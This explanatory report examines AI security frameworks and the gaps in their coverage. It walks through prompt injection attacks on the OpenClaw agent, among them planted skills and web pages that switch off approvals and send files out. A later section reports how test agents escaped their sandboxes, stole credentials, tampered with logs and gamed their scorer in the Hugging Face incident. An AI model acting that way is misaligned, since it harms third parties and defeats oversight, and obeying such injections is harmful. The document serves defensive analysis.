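Three studies from 2026 tried to measure which threats the frameworks leave out. One compared OWASP's list with recorded attacks, another scored 16 frameworks against a long list of possible threats, and the third measured coverage against six security goals. A coverage score is the share of these attacks, threats or goals that a framework addresses, so it depends on which ones a study includes as much as on the framework.

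### Recorded attacks against OWASP's list

*Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) checks 52 ATLAS case studies against OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications. It uses directed content analysis, in which coders look for fixed categories in each text. It reports "substantial but uneven alignment" and three kinds of gap.

First, some OWASP categories rarely appear in the ATLAS cases. The abstract doesn't name them, but Misinformation is probably one, because ATLAS records attacks and a model can mislead someone without being attacked. A category's rarity in ATLAS is weak evidence that the risk is rare, because a case study exists only if somebody wrote it up, and the collection is small and growing. MITRE had 33 case studies in September 2025, and Vectra AI counted 42 that November. Ten more about one kind of attack would bring the total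 to 52 and make up almost a fifth of it.

The second kind of gap concerns vulnerabilities specific to a modality, meaning a type of data such as text, images or sound. For example, altering a stop sign to fool a car's image classifier has no obvious place on OWASP's list, which is for language-model applications. Ogbanufe and Agrawal probably used the 2025 edition, since the next one came out only in August 2026. The newer edition covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video, so part of this gap may have closed, but the stop sign attack still falls outside a list about language models.

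Third, OWASP has no category for attackers' preparation. Before Zenity's researchers emailed their Copilot victim, they refined the malicious instructions on their own copy of the product. ATLAS has a technique for this step. OWASP's omission suits its purpose, because a developer can't repair anything on an attacker's computer, but an analyst looking for early signs of an attack needs ATLAS.

This is a short paper in a conference track for emerging research, and its abstract gives no counts or measure of agreement between coders. "Substantial" could therefore mean that 60 percent or 90 percent of the cases fit OWASP's list. The kinds of gap are more useful than the overall finding because anyone can check them against the two frameworks.

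### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

A much larger comparison appeared in March 2026. It concerns multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up work and often share memory and tools. The researchers first collected technical descriptions of such systems. They then used generative AI to work out possible threats and had domain experts validate the results. This produced 193 threats in nine categories. The researchers gave each of 16 frameworks a score on every threat:

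- 1 for minimal guidance
- 2 for moderate, indirect guidance
- 3 for a direct and specific mitigation

A framework "covers" a threat if it scores at least 2 for that threat. OWASP's work on agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3 percent. The table compares it with four others, using counts calculated from the published figures.

| Framework | Threats scored 2 or 3 | Threats scored 3 |
|---|---|---|
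| OWASP's agentic guidance | 126 (65.3%) | 28 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 102 (52.8%) | 19 |
| AI security framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 98 (50.8%) | 2 |
| AI accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office | 79 (40.9%) | 0 |
| Responsible AI guidelines from the US Defense Innovation Unit | 12 (6.2%) | 0 |

A score of 2 is easy to get. ENISA's 2023 framework has no guidance on prompt injection, yet it scores only two percentage points below ATLAS. The Government Accountability Office tells agencies to monitor and supervise their AI but specifies no technical controls, and its framework is still counted as covering two-fifths of the threats. The last column is more useful to a developer deciding what to build, and there ATLAS scores far higher than both.

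OWASP's 65.3 percent is also the combined coverage of five documents, including a threat taxonomy, guidance on MAESTRO and a collection of security controls. The list of ten risks for agents covers less on its own.

### Does any framework cover most of a category?

The researchers also claim that no framework covers more than half the threats in any category. That can't be right if OWASP covers 65.3 percent of all 193 threats, because covering at most half of each category would mean covering at most half of the total.

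Their own category results contradict the claim as well. The table gives the highest mean score that any framework achieved in each category.

| Category | Threats | Best framework | Its mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and provenance | 19 | OWASP | 2.16 |
| Injection | 7 | OWASP, ATLAS and the Pentagon's toolkit | 2.14 |
| Memory poisoning | 16 | OWASP | 2.12 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | ATLAS | 2.09 |
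| Workflow architecture | 16 | ATLAS | 2.06 |
| Agent-tool coupling | 21 | OWASP | 2.00 |
| Timing and monitoring | 12 | ENISA | 1.83 |
| Data leakage | 34 | The Pentagon's toolkit | 1.71 |
| Non-determinism | 34 | The Pentagon's toolkit | 1.68 |

The toolkit is a guide to responsible generative AI from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office. A framework must cover more than half the threats in a category to have a mean above 2, because if half scored 1, the other half would all have to score 3 just to bring the mean up to 2. The top five rows all have means above 2.

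The researchers probably meant the average framework. One of their charts gives each category's mean score across all 16 frameworks, and according to its caption, none reaches 1.6, the level at which they think a majority of frameworks provide meaningful coverage. That threshold is also questionable, because if every score were a 1 or a 2, any mean above 1.5, such as memory poisoning's 1.578, would already imply a majority.

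Non-determinism has the lowest mean score across the 16 frameworks, at 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340, both below the expected minimum of 2. These averages include several governance documents that were not meant to contain technical defences, so a low mean doesn't prove that a company will find no help. But the two categories also score lowest in the table of best results, so choosing a better framework wouldn't fully solve the problem.

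### Five threats that nobody covers

Five of the 193 threats scored 1 in every framework:

- exploitation of efficiency optimisation and resource constraints
- data leakage through the planning state of Monte Carlo tree search
- non-determinism in Monte Carlo tree search
- non-determinism in hierarchical task network planning
- other multi-agent trust exploitation risks

Three of the five gaps concern two planning methods and matter only to companies whose agents use them. Monte Carlo tree search chooses a plan by simulating many possible sequences of actions, and hierarchical task network planning breaks a task into smaller ones. The last gap is a catch-all category for "other" risks, and it is hard to see how any framework could offer a specific mitigation for it. Only the first looks like a gap that many companies would face.

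The same result means that at least one framework gives some guidance on each of the remaining 188 threats, or 97 percent of the list. The researchers emphasise how little each framework covers alone. A company that could read all 16 would instead have the problem of finding the relevant guidance.

### A threat list written with a generative model

There is a good argument for using a model here, because it can work through hundreds of components without fatigue and can start from descriptions of systems instead of an existing framework, so the list need not favour OWASP or MITRE. But a model can also keep producing plausible variations for as long as someone asks. The sub-entries beneath the 193 main threats include separate ones for falsely attributed evaluation results, evaluation artefacts and benchmark results. An expert could reasonably accept each of these on its own but still not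 want all three.

The experts' review seems to have missed some errors. Some descriptions contain sentences that break off and run into unrelated ones. One long entry under timing and monitoring describes a company that can't reconstruct its hiring decisions for a discrimination inquiry, which is a serious record-keeping failure but not an attack. The researchers caution that the threats are plausible attack routes and not necessarily confirmed vulnerabilities in any product. A score against this list measures how well a framework covers the threats that a model and its reviewers came up with, which may be quite different from what attackers will do.

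### The denominator problem

Suppose a framework addresses six of ten threats to the workplace assistant. It deals with poisoned memory but says nothing about runaway bills. Its score changes if someone rewrites the list, even though the framework stays the same:

| Change to the list | Threats addressed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Split poisoned memory into five threats | 10 of 14 | 71% |
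| Split runaway bills into five threats | 6 of 14 | 43% |
| Remove two unaddressed threats that need a second agent | 6 of 8 | 75% |

All four scores are correct, so a vendor could cite whichever one best helps it sell. The last row is the most informative for this company if its assistant works alone.

The multi-agent list has 7 injection threats and 34 non-determinism threats. A framework with perfect advice on the 7 injection threats and nothing else would score 3.6 percent, while one with only vague advice on the 34 non-determinism threats would score 17.6 percent. Most companies would learn more from the first. Weighting each threat by its likely cost would help, but each company would have to supply its own weights.

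The way a threat list is compiled can determine how well a framework scores against it. When Shen and colleagues compiled their 38 threats to MCP, they compared each candidate with OWASP's two lists and ATT&CK, marked it covered, partial or novel, and gave no new identifier to any that an existing framework fully described. This was a sensible way to avoid duplicates, but it makes the 38 useless for grading those frameworks, because the list leaves out the threats they handle best. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' test of three design methods had the opposite bias, because a threat earned credit only if it fitted one of OWASP's ten categories.

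*Closing the Chain* (2025), a study of attacks on software supply chains, examines ten frameworks and defines coverage as the share of a framework's defensive tasks that counter techniques from those attacks. It calls these tasks "matched" and the framework's other tasks "unused". Tasks that would have helped but aren't in the framework are "missing", and they don't affect the coverage score. If a framework had 6 matched, 4 unused and 12 missing tasks, its coverage would be 60 percent. Most readers would expect coverage to mean the share of needed tasks that the framework contains, which is 6 of 18, or 33 percent. Under the paper's definition, a framework with only one task would score 100 percent if that task was matched.

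### Risks that frameworks list and researchers neglect

A framework can name a risk for which nobody has tested a good defence. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in research on language models that companies rent as cloud services. They screened 1,487 papers, added more by following citations, and included 120 studies, 50 of which propose defences. A second coder checked a random sample of 30, and Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 across questions, so the coding is better documented than in the other two comparisons.

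Zhou and colleagues assigned each study to one or more of six security goals and rated how fully seven groups of frameworks and regulations cover those goals. They counted a goal as covered if a framework lists concrete threats or requirements for it, and as partly covered if the framework offers only general governance or an adjacent category.

| Goal | What it requires | Studies | OWASP's 2025 list and ATLAS |
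|---|---|---|---|
| Model and application confidentiality | Model weights and system prompts stay secret. | 25 | Covered |
| User and data confidentiality | Prompts, answers and training data stay secret. | 46 | Covered |
| Behavioural integrity | The model follows its provider's policy and the right person's instructions. | 53 | Covered |
| Service integrity | The customer gets the model it contracted for and an accurate bill. | 7 | Partly covered |
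| Availability and cost | The service stays responsive and costs stay within bounds. | 5 | Covered |
| Accountability and provenance | People can trace outputs and audit behaviour. | 5 | No entry cited |

OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance all list resource abuse, but none of the 50 defences targets availability and cost. Such a defence is warranted, because researchers have demonstrated the attack. They planted decoy reasoning problems in retrieved content, and the model gave the same answers but took up to 46 times as long on one set of questions. Employees using the workplace assistant might notice only that it had become slow, and the company would learn of the problem from its bill.

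Companies may still have defences that these counts miss. Zhou and colleagues counted only research with an experimental or formal evaluation, and they warn that their counts for the less-studied goals are lower bounds. A company can also cap spending without publishing a paper about it, as OWASP and MITRE both recommend. But an attacker who makes the assistant reach its cap by noon has disabled it for the afternoon. The literature lacks a tested way to recognise wasteful requests and let the others through.

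Service integrity, by contrast, has evidence of a problem but little coverage in the frameworks. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit of nine companies that served Meta's openly available Llama models. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the answers differed statistically from those of the model Meta released. A provider might have swapped in a cheaper version or changed the model's numerical precision to save money. Reasoning models add another problem because customers pay for hidden tokens they can't count. No framework in the comparison requires that customers be able to verify which model answered them or how many tokens it used. OWASP and ATLAS get partial credit because their supply chain entries cover malicious components.

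Zhou and colleagues made service integrity a goal because they thought earlier taxonomies had missed it, so the frameworks predictably do badly on it. The audit is better evidence of a gap than the rating.

### Recurring gaps, deliberate gaps and old versions

Resource abuse is one of two omissions that appear in more than one study, both under headings that look well covered. It has entries in OWASP's list and in ATLAS, but Zhou and colleagues found no tested defence for it, and exploitation of resource constraints is among the five threats that none of the 16 frameworks covers.

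The other is leakage through shared infrastructure. Zhou and colleagues give OWASP and ATLAS full marks for user confidentiality because both list data leaks. The multi-agent researchers split leakage into 34 threats and found minimal guidance on subjects such as streamed tokens and traffic at load balancers. Leaks can also occur when services, to save time, store the work they did on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way. An attacker who times the answers can then test guesses about what somebody else has typed. According to Zhou and colleagues, an audit of 17 commercial providers in late 2024 detected such storage at eight, seven of which shared it between users. The company with the workplace assistant should ask its supplier about this, since it can't find out from its own design.

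Other gaps are deliberate, or nearly so. OWASP leaves out attackers' preparation because developers can't fix it, and the governance documents leave engineering to others. Non-determinism is harder to classify. It is more a property of models than something an attacker does, so ATLAS could hardly list it as a technique. More frameworks should still include advice for testers to repeat each attack, as MITRE does in its CWE entry on prompt injection.

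Some scores were out of date when they were published. The multi-agent researchers describe the spring 2025 version of ATLAS, which had 14 tactics, before MITRE added its entries on poisoned agent memory and on theft through agents' tools. Zhou and colleagues use OWASP's 2025 list and older ATLAS names. A new edition can hardly change an average even when it matters a great deal to the company that uses it. If ATLAS had scored a full point higher on all 34 leakage threats, their mean score across the 16 frameworks would have risen only from 1.34 to 1.40.

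## Must there be a human attacker, and must AI be the target?

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of adversary techniques "targeting AI-enabled systems", which assumes that there is an adversary and that AI is the target. Some attacks do not fit this description. Criminals now use AI to break into ordinary computers, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into a company's systems although nobody had told them to.

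### Attacks on AI and attacks that use it

A thief who hijacks the workplace assistant with a planted email is attacking AI. A thief who has a chatbot write a phishing email to an employee is using AI to attack a person. Some attacks do both:

| | The target is a person or ordinary software | The target is an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **A person does the work** | A thief logs in with an employee's stolen password. | A thief writes the email that hijacks the assistant. |
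| **An AI system does the work** | An agent uses the stolen password to search the network for contracts. | An agent writes and tests thousands of versions of the email. |

MITRE created ATT&CK for attacks on conventional computer systems and ATLAS for attacks on AI systems. Neither matrix separates human attackers from AI attackers, because a technique describes an action regardless of who performs it. An AI agent that copies passwords out of a computer's memory may leave much the same traces as a person who does so.

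### What 832 banned accounts did with Claude

Anthropic has tested how well ATT&CK describes attackers who use its own model, Claude. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample excludes other banned accounts that had too little detail to map onto ATT&CK. The researchers summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of the matrix, which produced 13,873 observations.

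The observations cover all 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time. Guru and colleagues also count 482 "sub-techniques", which they elsewhere call "techniques". The figure probably combines the two. If it counted only sub-techniques, it would include nearly all of the 526 in the Enterprise and Mobile matrices of ATT&CK's October 2026 release, yet the accounts used only half of the techniques for evading defences.

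Most attackers used Claude for preparation. They used it to develop tools, mainly malware, in 69 percent of the accounts and to disguise files or code in 65 percent. They used it for lateral movement in only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score out of 100, with up to 35 points for the threat, including the user's intent and skill, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could help, and up to 30 for actual or potential consequences. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any factor makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, partly to catch an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit with a coding agent. If that user scored 0 for threat, 30 for the model's help and 20 for consequences (invented figures), the total would be 50.

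The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its score. The correlation was 0.27, so the number of techniques explains only about 7 percent (0.27²) of the variation in scores. The clearest example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for the group behind an espionage campaign it reported in November 2025. The group scored the full 100 points with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

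GTG-1002 stood out for how it combined its techniques. It connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to security-testing tools. The agent scanned networks, collected credentials and moved between systems without waiting for an instruction at each step. People directed the overall operation and the final removal of data.

Guru and colleagues conclude that ATT&CK has no way to record what made this group dangerous. The matrix has an identifier for each action, but none for an AI system that runs a whole intrusion, decides in real time where to go next or chooses its own targets. They want MITRE to add categories that span the existing techniques, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE.

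The study can't show how much of attackers' behaviour ATT&CK covers. Every observation fitted an existing category, but Guru and colleagues had selected accounts they could map, and behaviour with no ATT&CK entry may have dropped out when they reduced each account to a list of techniques. The accounts also cover only people whom one company caught. The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

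Google's evidence suggests that individual techniques may not need to change much. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google's threat researchers found attackers adopting software that manages teams of agents through an entire intrusion. The attackers still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems, but they work faster and on a larger scale.

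If so, orchestration is better treated as a property of an intrusion than as another technique. MITRE could add a field recording whether a person, a fixed script or an agent chose each step. This would matter to defenders because a company that needs an hour to cancel a stolen password may be fast enough to stop a human intruder but far too slow to stop an agent.

### What ATT&CK now includes

MITRE began adding techniques for attackers' use of AI before Anthropic's study appeared. According to the website Hermes Codex, the April 2026 release included two. Query Public AI Services covers attackers who research their targets with a public model, and Generate Content covers text, audio and video made with AI for purposes such as phishing. The release also included an entry on the GTG-1002 campaign. A campaign entry can describe in prose how an agent ran the operation, even if no technique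 covers what the agent did.

MITRE says the October release, ATT&CK v20, adds "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide by Rees, marks nine additions to Enterprise, including Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), both under Execution, and Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696), under Stealth. Judging by its name, the last probably covers ways to get past checks meant to keep out bots, which an attacker might need when using either an AI agent or an ordinary script.

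The same release has a campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign* apparently describes the same campaign, in which attackers targeted nine government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026, using Claude Code and an OpenAI model to automate work such as reconnaissance and credential theft.

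With the two prompt injection entries, ATT&CK now covers some attacks on AI as well as attacks that use it, so it overlaps with ATLAS, which has its own prompt injection entries. A security team that labels all its alerts with ATT&CK can now record a hijacked assistant as one step in a larger intrusion, but it still needs ATLAS for much of the detail. In Rees's copy, for example, ATT&CK's Persistence column has no equivalent of AI Agent Context Poisoning, so an analyst has no specific entry for an instruction left in the assistant's memory.

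The new entries don't meet Anthropic's main request either, because prompt injection is an attack on an AI system. A team that wants to record an agent running an intrusion still has to write it in the notes.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environments and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data or its products.

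The test was ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a program to retrieve a hidden answer. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. The unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. OpenAI concludes that a main cause of the incident was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. OpenAI says training had reinforced similar behaviour.

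METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, carried out a separate investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

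These explanations are compatible. OpenAI also found that most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but in their written reasoning they treated this as insufficient. They had read that the scorer would also check the method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not, so continuing the intrusion couldn't have improved their scores.

Neither investigation can establish the agents' motives with certainty. Both used the models' transcripts, and noze reports that 7 percent of those METR examined were spoofed. OpenAI also limited the outside review to 7–13 July, although it dates the first message between agents to May. Still, neither explanation involves anyone wanting to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

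### Tactics without an adversary

ATT&CK fits this incident better than ATLAS does, since the agents mostly broke into ordinary servers. The assignments below are the author's own.

| Tactic | What happened | Does it fit without an adversary? |
|---|---|---|
| Credential Access | Agents collected credentials from Hugging Face's servers. | Yes |
| Privilege Escalation | Agents gained full control of a Hugging Face server and administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. | Yes |
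| Lateral Movement | Agents spread from one group of Hugging Face servers to others. | Yes |
| Exfiltration | Agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. | Mostly, although no thief was waiting for the data |
| Command and Control | Agents coordinated their work on the message board. | Partly, because there was a channel but no outside operator |
| Stealth | Agents tried to tamper with logs. | Poorly, because Greenblatt describes this as part of the effort to fool the scorer |
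| Impact | Heavy agent activity caused an outage of an internal OpenAI service. | Only as an effect, because the outage was a by-product |

The tactics that fit best describe a change in what the intruder can do, such as opening a locked account or reaching another machine. An agent can seek that change to get a test answer, just as a thief seeks it to get money. Stealth and Impact depend more on what the intruder wants to do to somebody else. If an analyst files the log tampering under Stealth, colleagues will reasonably assume the intruder was trying to hide from them.

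MITRE ATLAS has a similar difficulty with prompt injection. Its *Indirect* entry assumes that an adversary planted the instructions. At Hugging Face, agents took up goals from other agents' messages. One agent paused over whether to run unauthorised code, and another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. This resembles indirect prompt injection, but the message came from another agent in the same evaluation.

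The incident also doesn't fit ATLAS's maturity levels. It goes beyond Demonstrated because the agents compromised a real company without permission. But Realized requires a "threat actor", and calling the agents one would stretch the term. If MITRE bases the level on whether an attack reached a real victim, Realized is the better label.

### Record the behaviour or analyse the hazard?

The victim's position gives the strongest reason to use the same matrix whoever is responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July. In the meantime, Hugging Face had to close the same holes and replace the same credentials whether the intruder was a criminal gang or an unsupervised test. Its staff could not have used a framework that required them to identify an adversary before recording anything.

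OWASP's agentic list and Zenity's matrix already include failures without an attacker, while NIST's taxonomy excludes them. Anthropic's score for banned accounts also supports including them, since an accidental exploit can spread as far as a deliberate one.

The argument for a separate method is that an attack matrix leaves out the causes. Engineers use hazard analysis on aircraft and chemical plants to work out how a system could cause harm even if everyone involved means well. Analysts applying it to OpenAI would ask why training rewarded cheating, why agents kept working on tasks that might have no solution, and why staff didn't connect the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. One OpenAI team had noticed the message board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled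 a related security incident in July didn't recognize its significance.

OpenAI's response to that earlier incident shows why the causes matter. On 5 July its security team began a routine clean-up, blocking a known weakness, removing exposed credentials and later rebuilding the affected service. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and rebuilt their message board. The repairs were sensible, but they didn't change the agents' difficult tasks or their tendency to cheat. OpenAI later concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

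Conventional hazard analysis isn't enough either. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick, but a stuck valve doesn't look for a way around the backup valve, as OpenAI's agents did at each barrier, much as a human intruder would. A company testing such agents therefore needs the matrix to predict what they might do after a barrier fails, and hazard analysis to find out why they would try to get past it.

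An analyst could use ATT&CK to record the actions in an incident and add a separate field for the cause, with the options "adversary", "agent acting without instructions" and "not yet known". The cause also matters outside the security team. Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) lists "rogue AI incidents" separately from AI-enabled attacks because each raises its own legal questions. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases more deeply, including how training and deployment produced the agents' "motives".

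The company with the workplace assistant can start with a smaller test. An employee asks for a contract she isn't allowed to open, and the testers check whether the assistant tells her so or tries to get it through another tool, another account or a colleague's saved notes. No outsider has planted instructions, so a test plan based only on ATLAS's prompt injection entries would miss this behaviour.

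## How defenders use the frameworks, and what a mapping shows

A defending team starts by deciding which entries apply to its own system. A public example is *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft that the OpenClaw community maintains for its open-source agent, which completes tasks across its user's systems without continuous supervision. The draft combines ATLAS with data flow diagrams and first lists the parts in scope. These include the software that runs the agent's tools, the gateway that checks who is connecting, the links to chat services such as WhatsApp and Slack, and a marketplace for "skills", the add-ons that extend the agent.

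Such a list quickly narrows down the techniques in the matrix. The marketplace makes supply chain techniques relevant, and the chat links let in text from strangers. The workplace assistant has no marketplace, but the company should keep the supply chain techniques if it uses an MCP server that somebody else runs, because that raises much the same problem as a skill.

### Four attacks on OpenClaw in ten days

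In February 2026 MITRE published an investigation of four attacks on OpenClaw and mapped each to ATLAS techniques:

| Date | What the researchers did | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | Found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet | Credentials for connected applications, and full control of the container the agent ran in |
| 26 January | Hid a malicious prompt in a skill and shared it on a public registry | The ability to run any code on the user's system |
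| 1 February | Built a web link that changes the agent's settings when the user clicks it | Control of the user's machine outside the agent's sandbox |
| 3 February | Planted instructions in a web page, using the special markers that control OpenClaw's model | A lasting channel for sending the agent new commands |

In the second case, weaknesses in an API also helped make the skill look trustworthy, and it had more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. The third attack exploits a flaw with a CVE identifier. The other three depend more on how OpenClaw handles trust and permissions, and MITRE argues that such abuses of an agent's ordinary features may be more dangerous than low-level bugs.

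Security researchers carried out all four attacks, which show how an attacker could combine OpenClaw's features. That is enough to start repairing it. MITRE also writes of the techniques "adversaries rely on" and treats the most frequent ones as the most likely, but four demonstrations by people looking for striking weaknesses can't show which techniques criminals prefer.

MITRE counts seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but doesn't name them in its text. Malicious Link, Escape to Host and Modify AI Agent Configuration are probably three of them, because their entries in MITRE's table had no mitigation yet, only the note "Still Under Investigation". "Unique" is too strong, because MITRE also says that people had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere. Any agent that can edit its own settings file has the same weakness as OpenClaw.

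### Finding the steps that attacks share

MITRE drew the attacks as paths on one graph. This kind of graph, an attack flow, shows what somebody did and how each action led to the next. Gandhi and colleagues instead work out their ATAG graphs from a description of the system, to show what an attacker could do.

Overlaying several flows shows which techniques recur. In the OpenClaw cases, these included direct and indirect prompt injection, AI Agent Tool Invocation and Modify AI Agent Configuration. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls them "chokepoint techniques". A defence against one of them can interrupt several attacks.

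Here are three invented paths to the contract files, for a version of the workplace assistant that needs an employee's approval before it sends mail:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The attacker sends a planted email | Prompt injection | Settings change: no more approvals | The mail tool sends the contracts |
| B | The attacker plants a web page | Prompt injection | An employee approves a misleading message | The mail tool sends the contracts |
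| C | The attacker steals an administrator's password | Login to the control panel | Settings change: no more approvals | The mail tool sends the contracts |

The mail tool appears in all three paths, prompt injection and the settings change each appear in two, and every other step appears in one. Defenders can't choose where to intervene by frequency alone, because some steps are easier to block than others. Suppose attackers try each path 100 times and would always succeed without new defences. A filter that stops 80 percent of injections leaves 20 successes on path A, 20 on B and 100 on C, or 140 in total. If the company instead makes the approval setting impossible to change from the assistant or its control panel, every attack on A and C fails, leaving only the 100 successes on B.

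A rule that contracts may be sent only to known suppliers' addresses would block all three paths. The mail server has to enforce it, because an attacker who can change the assistant's settings could switch off a rule kept in them.

Attackers may still be able to bypass a step that all the recorded paths share. On path A, for example, the attacker might send the contracts out inside an image URL instead. After choosing where to intervene, the team should therefore recheck its data flow diagram for other ways for data to leave.

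### From techniques to controls

MITRE's table for OpenClaw pairs each technique with a weakness in the agent and, where it has any, with mitigations from ATLAS. Five examples show how the links work:

| Technique | Weakness in OpenClaw | Mitigations in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection | The agent follows instructions in web results, messages and skills. | Guardrails; limits on tool use when the agent handles untrusted data |
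| AI Agent Context Poisoning | The agent stores web text, user commands and skill output in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry dates. | Memory hardening, separation of the agent's components, logging and others |
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | One agent can reach all files, credentials and the network without approval. | Tighter permissions for the agent and its tools |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Malicious input can make the agent disable its own security features. | None yet |
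| Exfiltration through the agent's tools | The agent chooses tools by reasoning that includes untrusted memory. | Human approval, guardrails, limits on tool use |

The second column is the most useful for a developer because it links a general technique to a specific fault they can fix. "Context poisoning" could mean many things, but a programmer can change a memory system that doesn't record where each note came from.

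The fourth row shows that MITRE had no mitigation for changing the agent's configuration, which was one of the most frequent techniques. Guardrails are the most common mitigation in the full table, listed against at least six techniques. That count doesn't measure how well they work, and David C's distrust of filters applies to any guardrail that looks for bad text.

Large organisations often have to show an auditor that they have certain controls, whatever the threat. MITRE's SAFE-AI report links ATLAS threats to controls in NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies use. A team can use these links to look up which of its existing requirements apply to an attack. For example, an analyst studying exfiltration through an agent's tools might look at the controls on least privilege, information flow and event logging (this list is an illustration,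 not SAFE-AI's own).

Such a link can hide a failure as well as reveal one. The company may have passed its least-privilege audit because every employee's account has the right permissions, even though the assistant logs in with an account that can open everyone's files. The auditor has to check the permissions on the assistant's account.

### What a green square means

The team also needs detections, which are rules that raise an alert when certain events appear in the logs. Most commercial products tag each rule with an ATT&CK technique. Teams then colour the techniques that have a rule green on the matrix and report the result as coverage. The security company UltraViolet now sells coverage scorecards for both ATT&CK and ATLAS, according to Help Net Security's *UltraViolet Cyber Equinox measures detection coverage against MITRE frameworks* (2026).

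In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues tested whether ATT&CK coverage is a sound measure. They compared the rules of three commercial products, as of October 2022, with the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix. Each product covered between 48 and 55 percent of the techniques. When they removed rules for low and medium risks, which analysts are less likely to act on, coverage fell to 25 or 26 percent.

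One of those rules, from the product Carbon Black, covers only a small part of the technique it is tagged with. It looks for a Windows program, wevtutil.exe, running with a command that clears event logs, but its tag is Indicator Removal, which includes many other ways of destroying traces. An attacker who deletes the logs with a different program doesn't trigger the rule, yet the technique's square is still green. About a tenth of the techniques in each product had only one rule.

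Full coverage isn't a sensible goal either. None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Virkud and colleagues read the techniques' descriptions and found three reasons: detection would produce too many false alarms or otherwise work badly, the activity happens on systems the product can't monitor, or a rule would need knowledge of the particular company. The products had rules for only six techniques across the two tactics that cover an attacker's preparation. ATLAS's AI Attack Staging column will have the same problem.

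The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has proposed a better measure, called implementation coverage. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) defines an implementation as a distinct way of carrying out a technique. For example, an intruder can create a Windows scheduled task with PowerShell, schtasks.exe, an XML file or a Registry edit, and each method leaves different traces. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, the technique's implementation coverage is 2/8.

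Feffer adds two measures of quality, robustness and precision. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the signal. A rule that looks for a particular filename is not very robust, because renaming the file defeats it. Precision is how well the signal separates attacks from normal work. The Center has built a calculator that works out all three scores from a team's rules.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also examined 144 detection rules that use Windows Security logs and are written in Sigma, an open format. It concluded that the rules' ATT&CK mappings alone didn't show how deep or good the coverage was. A follow-up on the hacking group Volt Typhoon found that high technique coverage could hide gaps in implementation coverage and weaknesses in robustness and precision.

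Like other coverage scores, this one depends on its denominator, which is a catalogue of implementations. The Center built the catalogue from ATT&CK's examples and a public set of tests, and used a language model for much of the sorting. The list of missed implementations is therefore more useful than the fraction, because a team can write rules for them.

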